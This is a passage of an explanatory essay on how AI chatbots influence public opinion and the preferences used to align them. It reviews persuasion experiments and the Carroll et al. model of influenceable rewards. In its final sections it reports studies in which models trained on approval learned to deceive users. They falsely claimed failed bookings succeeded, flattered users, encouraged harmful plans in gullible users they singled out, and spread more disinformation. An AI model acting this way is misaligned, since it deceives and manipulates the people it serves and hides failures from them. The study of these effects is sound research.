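First, a single model can reach a very large public. Schools and broadcasters have long reached millions of people with the same message, so this is a difference of degree. That difference can still decide an outcome, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large poll and shared ones don't. Suppose a popular chatbot leans slightly against the proposal with 53 per cent support. Support among people without a settled opinion might fall from 50 to 45 per cent. Total support would then be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5 per cent, which is no longer a majority,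 even though nobody with a settled opinion had changed it. If the same people had asked their friends, who lean in different directions, much of the effect would probably have cancelled out.

Chatbots also influence people through personal conversation, as friends, teachers and doctors do. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean, who worried that patients partly form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, so leaving the decision to the patient does not remove the doctor's influence. This too is a difference of degree, but chatbots are unusual in holding individual conversations with millions of people, which neither advertisers nor friends could do. If personal contact is as powerful as Bowles suggests, the weak effect of advertising is not very reassuring about chatbots. But people may not trust a chatbot as they trust a friend, and only experiments can settle how much influence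 chatbots have.

The third difference is optimisation, meaning that training makes answers more likely if people respond well to them. This is a large difference of degree but not a new kind of influence, although most of Bowles's mechanisms can work without anyone intending them to. Advertisers and political campaigns have always tried out messages and kept the ones that worked, but training can use far more responses and adjust whole conversations instead of slogans.

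If AI's influence on preferences differs in kind from earlier influences, the most likely reason is retraining. When developers retrain a model on preferences that it has influenced, those preferences become the standard of good behaviour for the next model, so the influence changes the standard by which people would judge it. A school shapes its pupils, but it doesn't rewrite the syllabus every term to match what they have come to like. An advertiser wants to change people's tastes, but its aim is still profit, and outsiders can see when profit conflicts with the public's interests.

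Lindblom had already described something close to this. People judge a democracy's responsiveness by voters' wishes, and in his account business helps to produce those wishes. Retraining therefore distinguishes AI from schools and advertising, but much less clearly from business in a democracy. The closest precedent for the feedback loop is itself a serious and unsolved problem, so it does little to defend the loop. Whether alignment becomes circular depends on when influenced preferences still have authority.

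### The case for asking anyway

There is still reason to consult the public, because someone has to decide how the system should behave. If the public doesn't, the developer's employees, outside experts or government officials will, and their preferences were also shaped by earlier influences. Converse's estimate for Congress suggests that political elites are more consistent than the public, but consistency shows only that they have opinions, not that those opinions would serve everyone else.

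People's answers are also more orderly than the word "constructed" might suggest. The reversals in Las Vegas went overwhelmingly in one direction, so a survey designer can anticipate them and ask the question in two ways. *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values* (Irwin, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) did this with cleaner air and consumer goods. Respondents favoured cleaner air more when they had to choose, and the goods more when they said how much they would pay. According to Slovic, 41 per cent of respondents reversed their preference in this way when the alternative to cleaner air was a better computer. That is a large share, but most respondents did not, and a developer could reasonably give more weight to preferences that stay the same under both questions.

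Some opinions are also quite firm. Converse found that party loyalties were far more stable than opinions on policy, and that people's answers about a familiar social group were steadier than their answers about foreign aid. Answers like these are good enough for broad decisions, such as whether chatbots should try to persuade their users, but too coarse for a cut-off as exact as the one in Collective Constitutional AI.

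The defence is weakest on subjects that most people have never considered, which probably include many details of how a chatbot should behave. Polis lets participants pass on a statement, so people without an opinion don't have to invent one. Anthropic's spam filter favoured people already interested in AI, so the remaining participants may have been close to an issue public, whose answers should be more stable than most. Converse recommended setting everyone else aside when studying opinion on an issue. Excluding them is harder to justify when choosing a target for AI, because people who have never thought about how chatbots should give medical advice may still have to rely on that advice.

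## How much do AI systems change public opinion?

To find out how much a chatbot changes people's opinions, researchers randomly assign some people to use it and others to do something else, then compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the second group's opinions are roughly what the first group's would have been without the chatbot. The difference between the groups is influence in the sense defined earlier, but only from one conversation or one page of text. The size of that difference depends heavily on whether the researchers told the model to persuade people.

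### Deliberate persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest project of this kind, with three experiments covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

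The models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Telling them to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But when a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, an automated check rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. People who have talked to such a model may report preferences based on false beliefs.

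An ordinary update can also change how persuasive a chatbot is. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o seem to have differed only in the training after the text-prediction stage, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By comparison, the researchers predict that training a model with a hundred times more computing power would add 3.2 points. So a developer who retrains a model every year can't assume that its influence will stay the same.

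Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025, they recruited 12,988 people and asked some of them whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at US state colleges. Support was 20 percentage points higher among people who had talked with a chatbot than among people who had watched an unrelated video. A video of a human advocate raised support by 13.5 points. These figures count people who moved from opposition or indifference to support, so they can't be compared directly with average movement on a 100-point scale. The comparison was also somewhat unequal, because the advocate's video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns.

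Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human and AI persuaders more fairly by having both use text. They matched 6,923 people with a human or AI persuader and used a chat about a neutral topic as the control. On political issues, the AI systems moved people by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary survey workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them did not significantly improve their results.

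However, the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a debater's speed and length, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage seems to come more from how much it writes than from any special insight into people. This is only partly reassuring, since the chatbots people use every day write at full speed.

### Ordinary use

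Few people talk to chatbots that have been instructed to change their minds. University of Washington researchers tested an intermediate case, in which they gave ChatGPT a political slant but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. The participants were 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats (GeekWire, *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*). The researchers added hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" and had participants discuss subjects they probably knew little about, such as covenant marriage (PsyPost, *A few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*). The slanted chatbots still influenced their opinions, often by reframing the topic (UW News, *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, 2025).

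A writing assistant can influence people even without a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone, an effect of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The critical assistant shifted views by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

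On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and most did not simply accept the assistant's text. Few noticed the slant. Even among people whose view the assistant opposed, only 30 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong to explore what such a system could do, so a commercial assistant would probably be less one-sided and have a smaller effect.

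Cornell University researchers have since repeated the finding in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already have firm opinions. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If this second-hand figure is right, an assistant with a strong slant can shift people's opinions about as far as a chatbot that argues with them.

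*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and developing the AI's suggestions. Someone who rejects a suggestion has still had to think about it, and may never have thought of the argument she would otherwise have made.

AI summaries in search results require even less engagement. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or, for the control group, no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries about harms also changed support for related policies by 0.23 standard deviations, but those about benefits had no detectable effect on it. Summaries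 about benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI and on those who knew little about the topic.

The researchers chose the slant in all of these experiments, and there is much less evidence about what chatbots do by themselves. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which people read the summaries that popular chatbots write when asked a simple question about history. The summaries changed readers' social and political opinions, even though nobody had told the chatbots to persuade. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the shifts as subtle and notes that they occurred even when the summaries were accurate. A developer could therefore remove every false statement from a chatbot's answers and still influence what the public asks for, because someone has to decide which true facts to include.

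### From opinions to signatures

Public consultations depend on what people think and on who takes part. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. Some first talked with a model that argued for the petition, and others with one that discussed a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026, when the researchers used different instructions.

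Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (0.05). Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. One likely reason is that the conversations changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

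A chatbot could therefore change the result of an open consultation without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose 500 residents support a proposal, 500 oppose it, and 10 per cent of each side would normally respond. The council would receive 50 responses from each side. If a chatbot encouraged supporters to respond and raised their rate to 30 per cent, the council would receive 150 responses in favour and 50 against, and would record 75 per cent support. A developer who invited comments on a website would be fully exposed to this problem, whereas Anthropic's experiment was less exposed because a survey company recruited its participants.

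### What remains after a month, or ten

Most of the studies measured opinions immediately after people used the AI. The few follow-ups found that much of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after one month in the 2025 project, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The study with expert persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues give a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months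 later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

If the change in opinion had kept fading as fast as it did in the first month, almost none of it would have remained after ten months. Yet 1.9 points remained, which suggests that the fading slows and a small effect persists. This is a rough inference, because the two follow-ups involved different models and participants.

How far these results apply to regular users depends on the effect of repeated exposure, which Hackenburg and colleagues name as a question for future research. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, seven conversations would have a lasting effect as large as the immediate effect of one. But later conversations may add almost nothing, since the person has already heard the arguments. A chatbot might also keep a change in opinion from fading by returning to the subject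 every few weeks. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, so which of these happens matters more than whether one conversation moves people 9 points or 14.

### Do values change too?

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's attitudes to policies, and those attitudes mix beliefs with values. Factual claims played a strong role in persuasion, which suggests that much of the change was in people's beliefs. In the 2025 project, telling the model to appeal to the listener's own moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.

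Preferences between candidates also seem harder to move than opinions on policies, perhaps because party loyalty is stable, as Converse documented. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 participants in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

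*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing values. In the study, 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending, with help from either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the decision around particular values. The framing alone changed people's budgets. But a chatbot can do this by reminding people of a value they already hold, just as Ana gave a different answer on the council's second form although her values hadn't changed.

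To show that a value had changed, researchers would need to find the effect in other decisions, as Bowles required of any claim about new preferences. For example, someone who came to care more about security after discussing defence should also give it more weight when voting on policing. Until researchers test this over months, Konya and colleagues' idea of asking the public about objectives instead of behaviour has some support, but mostly from a lack of evidence that AI changes values. That lack of evidence does not show that values are safe from AI's influence.

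### What averaging removes

A developer who consults the public mostly sees what all these individual shifts add up to. Suppose 1,000 people each shift 5 points on a 100-point scale, and a coin toss decides each person's direction. Most of the shifts cancel out. The average typically moves by the size of one shift divided by the square root of the number of people:

5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.16 points

If all 1,000 people shift in the same direction, the average moves 5 points, about 32 times as far.

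Real influence probably lies in between. If 60 per cent of people shift up by 5 points and 40 per cent shift down by 5 points, the average rises by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point. Asking 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would reduce the random part of the change to about 0.016 points but would not reduce this 1-point rise. The larger sample may even make matters worse, because its smaller margin of error gives people more confidence in the result.

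A second experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that opinions would still shift in a common direction if chatbots argued equally for both sides. In November 2025, the researchers had four models argue against whatever each of 6,157 participants believed about the minimum wage or tuition for immigrants. The models raised support for the liberal policy by 17 to 26 percentage points among its opponents, but reduced it by only 8 to 12 points among its supporters.

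Averaged over the four models, these effects are about 21 and 10 points. If the public were evenly divided and everyone had one such conversation, total support would change by 0.5 × 21 − 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 points, even though the chatbots argued equally often for each side. The researchers can't tell whether the models argued better for liberal policies or whether the conservatives in their sample were easier to persuade. They tested only two issues, so the direction could differ on others.

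A steady average can also hide a lot of influence. In the coin-toss example, all 1,000 people changed their opinions, but the target hardly moved.

### How a small shift rewrites a constitution

If a constitution includes only principles whose support passes a cut-off, a shift of 2 or 3 points in average opinion can add or remove a principle, even though a shift that small might otherwise matter little.

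In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement's score, the product of its support in the two groups, had to reach 0.723. Suppose two statements about medical questions each have equal support in both groups, and support for each then changes by 3 percentage points because people get used to a cautious chatbot.

| Statement | Support before | Score before | Support after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
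| AI should answer medical questions directly | 87% | 0.757 (in) | 84% | 0.706 (out) |
| AI should refer people with medical questions to a doctor | 83% | 0.689 (out) | 86% | 0.740 (in) |

The constitution would still contain the same number of ideas, and large majorities would still support both statements. But the next model would learn to refer people to a doctor instead of answering their questions. If this made people even more used to cautious chatbots, the next consultation could widen the gap.

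How developers set the cut-off affects which shifts in opinion change the result. Anthropic's researchers took the 95 highest-scoring ideas, so if AI made people slightly less enthusiastic about every idea, the ranking could stay the same. A document made this way changes when opinions on some subjects shift relative to others. Chain of Alignment instead required more than 75 per cent support for each objective, so a general loss of enthusiasm could remove objectives without replacing them.

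Even random changes of opinion don't fully cancel out, so they can push support below a fixed threshold. Suppose 77 per cent of people support an objective, and each person then has a 5 per cent chance of switching sides. Supporters outnumber opponents, so more people stop supporting the objective than start. Support falls to 0.95 × 77 + 0.05 × 23 = 74.3 per cent, and the objective fails.

These effects are largest for statements near the cutoff for inclusion, where a small shift could remove a principle that only just qualified. A shift of 3 points would not remove a statement with 97 per cent support, so the core of a public constitution should be fairly safe from modest influence.

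### From paid surveys to the public

Most of the large experiments recruited paid participants through Prolific. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but people who would never join such a study may respond differently. Payment also gives participants a reason to keep reading, whereas a voter at home may never open a chatbot, or may close the window when it begins to argue about immigration. Participants in the 2025 project could stop after two turns and still receive their basic fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, at least after being paid to start.

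Few people outside a survey have such a conversation on any particular issue. If a fifth of the public had one, and it shifted their views by the 1.9 points that remained after ten months, average opinion would move by 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38 points. If regular use somehow sustained the full 12.9 points, the average would move by about 2.6 points, close to the shift in the medical example. Both figures assume all the chatbots argue for the same side.

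The experiments also left out opposing arguments. A resident who hears a chatbot's case for closing the high street will also hear from neighbours and shopkeepers, and perhaps from another chatbot. Competing messages should reduce the overall effect, but the second experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that they need not cancel it. A company that builds the models can also decide which positions they argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give the company influence even if everyone had equal access.

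A chatbot's influence also depends on what it replaces. If a person would have read the same thing in their newspaper, the chatbot has no influence in the sense used here, however persuasive it is. An experiment that compares a political conversation with a chat about a neutral topic can't detect this, so it will overstate the difference that AI makes.

Other features of the experiments could make them understate AI's effect on public opinion. Most people in the control groups already encounter a lot of AI-written text, and many probably use chatbots themselves. The comparison therefore measures the effect of one more conversation and misses any earlier influence on both groups. The experiments also didn't focus on how a chatbot should behave, which is what a constitution has to settle. People have thought less about this than about immigration, and some of the evidence from search summaries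 suggests that people are easier to influence on unfamiliar subjects.

In almost all of these experiments, researchers chose the position the AI would favour. Developers who train a chatbot on human approval don't have to choose one, so which way the chatbot shifts opinion depends partly on which answers the training rewards.

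## Does training on human approval reward changing what people want?

A chatbot trained on human approval could earn higher scores by giving better answers, as its developers hope, or by changing how people judge its answers. The score looks the same either way, so the chatbot might learn to influence people even though nobody told it to.

How likely training is to reward changing what people want depends on what it maximises. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model of one person and one AI system.

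### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives the step a score. The system's way of choosing actions is its policy. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon, H.

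In the standard version, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change with the person, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

- s is the state of the world outside the person.
- θ (theta) is the person's evaluative state, meaning anything that affects her judgments, such as her values, beliefs and moods.
- a is the system's action.
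- P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ after action a.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person in evaluative state θ would give to that step.

One transition rule covers both the world and the person, so an action can change either or both. If a chatbot tells Ana that shops in similar towns kept their customers, her θ changes but the high street does not. The model represents this change in belief in the same way as a change in how much she values quiet. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to separate changes in belief from changes in values, but they doubt that current methods of learning from human feedback can.

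By their definition, a system influences a person if her later evaluative states, or the probabilities of those states, differ from what they would be under an inaction policy, which always does nothing. This is the same kind of comparison as between T(n) and U(n), applied to one person.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for a step turns him back. Bob normally gives the conspiracy content −100 points, but he gives it +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows it three times and adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

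Whether that is the best policy depends on what inaction would score. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob's case as mathematically identical to one in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. If Bob has the same payoffs as Diana, his ordinary self gives inaction 10 points a step. Inaction then scores higher over one step (10 to −100) and two steps (20 to 0). Influence scores higher over three steps (100 to 30), and its lead grows by 90 points with each further step. Even if inaction scored 0, influence would score higher from three steps onwards.

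If Bob gave the idea −1,000 to show that he really hated it, Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one version of Bob is worth as much as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute this assumption.

When Diana is tired, she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her, but once she has energy she is glad that it does. Many people would side with the later, energetic Diana but with the earlier, ordinary Bob, although the numbers are the same in both cases. A formula that uses only these numbers couldn't give priority to the later self in one case and the earlier self in the other, so someone has to judge which influence is acceptable.

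### Whose score should count?

Developers can choose whose judgment the system should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, three of which differ only in the evaluative state they use. In these formulas, Σ adds up all the steps from t = 0 to t = H − 1:

- Real-time reward uses the person's judgment at each step: Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); θ(t)).
- Final reward uses her judgment at the end: Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); θ(H)).
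- Initial reward uses her judgment at the start: Σ R(s(t), a(t), s(t+1); θ(0)).

Bob's totals over three steps, again with 10 points for inaction, are very different under the three objectives.

| Objective | Conspiracy theories at every step | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | −300 | 30 |

Final reward gives the strongest incentive to influence Bob, because his original objection doesn't count. Even a single step is enough to create that incentive, since the changed Bob gives that step 100 points in retrospect.

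Real-time reward can favour influence that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. After being influenced, she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. She still prefers inaction by 5 points, but she now scores both options higher. Three steps of inaction total 15 points, whereas influencing her twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A chatbot could similarly raise its ratings by making its users easier to please, without improving its answers.

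Initial reward seems safer, because the system gains nothing from making Bob like what he now dislikes. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system earns the most reward by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his ordinary self, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would then object. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because if the system had kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

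Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but the life would make him miserable. A system that maximises his initial reward does not count his later preferences, so it encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he gives his new life −10 points at every step.

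### Five other objectives

The remaining objectives try to avoid these problems:

- Natural shifts reward uses the judgments that the person would have had at each step without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind. But the poet would have kept his ambition without the system, so the system would still push him into a life he dislikes.
- Constrained real-time reward maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the person's evaluative states exactly as they would be under inaction. This rules out influence, and in most of the paper's examples it also rules out everything except inaction.
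- Myopic reward counts only the current step. It protects the ordinary Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way.
- Privileged reward uses one evaluative state that someone has chosen as the right one, such as what the person would want if she knew more and thought faster. The result depends on choosing well, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what such an ideal person would say.
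- ParetoUD requires every evaluative state that the person could reach to approve of the policy.

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if each of the person's possible selves scores the whole sequence of steps at least as high as inaction. ParetoUD then discards any policy that the system could improve for one self without making it worse for another.

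This can permit useful influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in either case would agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The system is therefore allowed to encourage either career.

For Bob, ParetoUD permits only inaction, because his ordinary self rejects the conspiracy theories. Bob's conspiracy-theorist self would dislike inaction just as strongly, at −100 points a step with Diana's payoffs, but he cannot veto it because the rule only requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction. Diana's trainer would also have to stay silent, since the tired Diana doesn't want a nudge. The rule protects people from outcomes that any of their possible selves would consider worse than having no system, but it also gives the status quo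 an advantage that no later self can challenge.

### Short and long horizons

Bob's case suggests that an easy remedy is to make the system plan only one or two steps ahead. A short horizon does prevent some influence. It rules out plans that need more steps, and a plan that loses points at first may not have time to make up the loss.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step would choose it, while one that optimizes further ahead might not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons in its recommendations. A longer horizon may also make slower strategies worthwhile, such as getting users addicted.

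Shortening or lengthening the horizon may not reliably remove the incentive to influence people. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually turning negative. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

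Theorem 1 of the paper extends Bob's arithmetic to a wider class of cases. It assumes that there are finitely many states, nothing happens by chance, and the person has only two possible evaluative states and can't return to the first. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after influencing her than it ever could without influencing her, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence her.

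The proof works because the loss from influencing a person is limited, while the gain keeps growing. If changing the person loses 1,000 points in total but then gains 2 extra points per step, the gains make up for the loss after 500 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he can change back, although the same reasoning applies to him.

The theorem doesn't show that a real training algorithm would find such a policy, or that the influence would be bad, since a tutor who gets a pupil to love reading could satisfy the same conditions. It also doesn't establish how much the system would gain in practice, which depends on how easily people change and how much higher they then score the system.

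It's also hard to know how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site recommends whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but each prediction covers the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the site repeatedly retrains the predictor on new sessions, and the predictions are accurate enough, the site ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. A developer could therefore build a system that effectively plans far ahead just by choosing a long-term measure of success.

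### Incentives and side effects

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person, even by accident. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting unpredictably, and its unpredictability makes people anxious. The anxiety doesn't increase the system's reward, but the objective still meets Carroll and colleagues' definition. They prefer this wide definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

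Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which there is an incentive only if changing people is a means to a higher score. This definition is more helpful for finding remedies. If a chatbot flatters people because flattery earns approval, a developer can try to stop rewarding it, but there may be no reward to remove when people grow cautious because they keep reading cautious answers. The Yale study of history summaries doesn't show whether training favoured those summaries because of their effect on readers.

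One way to tell the two apart is to change what earns approval and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changes too. Researchers have done something close to this with simulated users.

### What language models learn from approval

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small language model Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The researchers collected conversations and ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the updated model.

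They tried four kinds of conversation, in which the model learned rather different things:

- In therapy conversations, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave better ratings if the chatbot supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.
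- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- In advice conversations, users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to try it.

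The original model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and political conversations, this behaviour was sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The model gained by supporting a desire or opinion that the user already had. It couldn't have gained from changing what the user wanted later, because each of these conversations ended after one reply.

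The booking model came closer to changing what people want. It couldn't provide the trip, so it sometimes tried to make the user stop wanting it. The advice conversations are closest to Bob's case, because the model influenced the user's choice and then received better ratings for it. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful activity and to rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such a reward, but it doesn't measure how often real users would offer one.

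The strongest evidence that the reward caused the behaviour comes from a version of the therapy conversations in which most users gave good ratings only for good advice. A minority, who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it supported harmful plans. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and supported harmful plans only for them, even when they made up 2 per cent of users. This pattern points to the reward because a general decline in the model's behaviour would have affected everyone.

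Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' test results but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

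In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, compared two messages at a time, and the model learned from the one most of them preferred. Some models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

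The trained models became slightly more popular and, in most cases, less honest, although they had been instructed to stay truthful. After training on reasons, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, a relative increase of 189 per cent but an absolute increase of only about 3 percentage points. In the election task, the other model's win rate was 54.9 per cent, and the share of its statements that contained disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent.

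The second model was an exception. Its posts also became more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, so training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest. The effect seems to depend on the model, the task and which changes happen to win approval.

El and Zou tested one of the sales models on humans, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This suggests that what a model learns from simulated people can also work on real ones. But it doesn't show that the descriptions changed what people wanted from a product, because a person can choose a better-sounding description without wanting anything different.

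Sycophancy has also appeared in a widely used product, not just in small models and with simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

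None of this measures whether approval training makes a chatbot change people's lasting preferences. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to use a model from before or after such training, then ask them weeks later what they want. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, but they told both to persuade, and it's not clear which part of the training made the newer one more persuasive.

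Flattery might also keep preferences from changing. People whose chatbot always agrees with them may become harder to persuade because they hear fewer reasons to reconsider. In terms of the Bob example, a sycophantic chatbot behaves more like a system that maximises initial reward than like one that turns people into conspiracy theorists.

### From one user to the public

Bob is both the person the system influences and the person who scores it. In ordinary RLHF these are usually different people, because annotators score the answers and the public later uses the chatbot. This training rewards whatever wins over the annotators, including flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of inconvenient information. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

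A reward model built once from annotators' judgments also separates training from the public's preferences. It stays the same while the language model trains, so changing those preferences can't increase the score, and the language model has no direct incentive to change them. Flattery that worked on annotators will often work on users too, but the resulting influence on the public would be a side effect. The separation largely disappears when developers train on users' own ratings, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation.

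Having many users doesn't dilute the incentive, because a habit that raises everyone's rating by 1 point also raises the average by 1 point.

Training can also reward a habit that works on only a few people, if the model can recognise them. Suppose flattery raises the ratings of 2 per cent of users and lowers those of the other 98 per cent. If the model flatters everyone, the average rating rises only if the gain per susceptible user is more than 49 times the loss per other user (0.98 / 0.02 = 49). If it flatters only the susceptible users, any gain raises the average. If their ratings rose from 20 to 90 while the others stayed at 80, the average would rise from 78.8 to 80.2, which the developer might take for a modest improvement.

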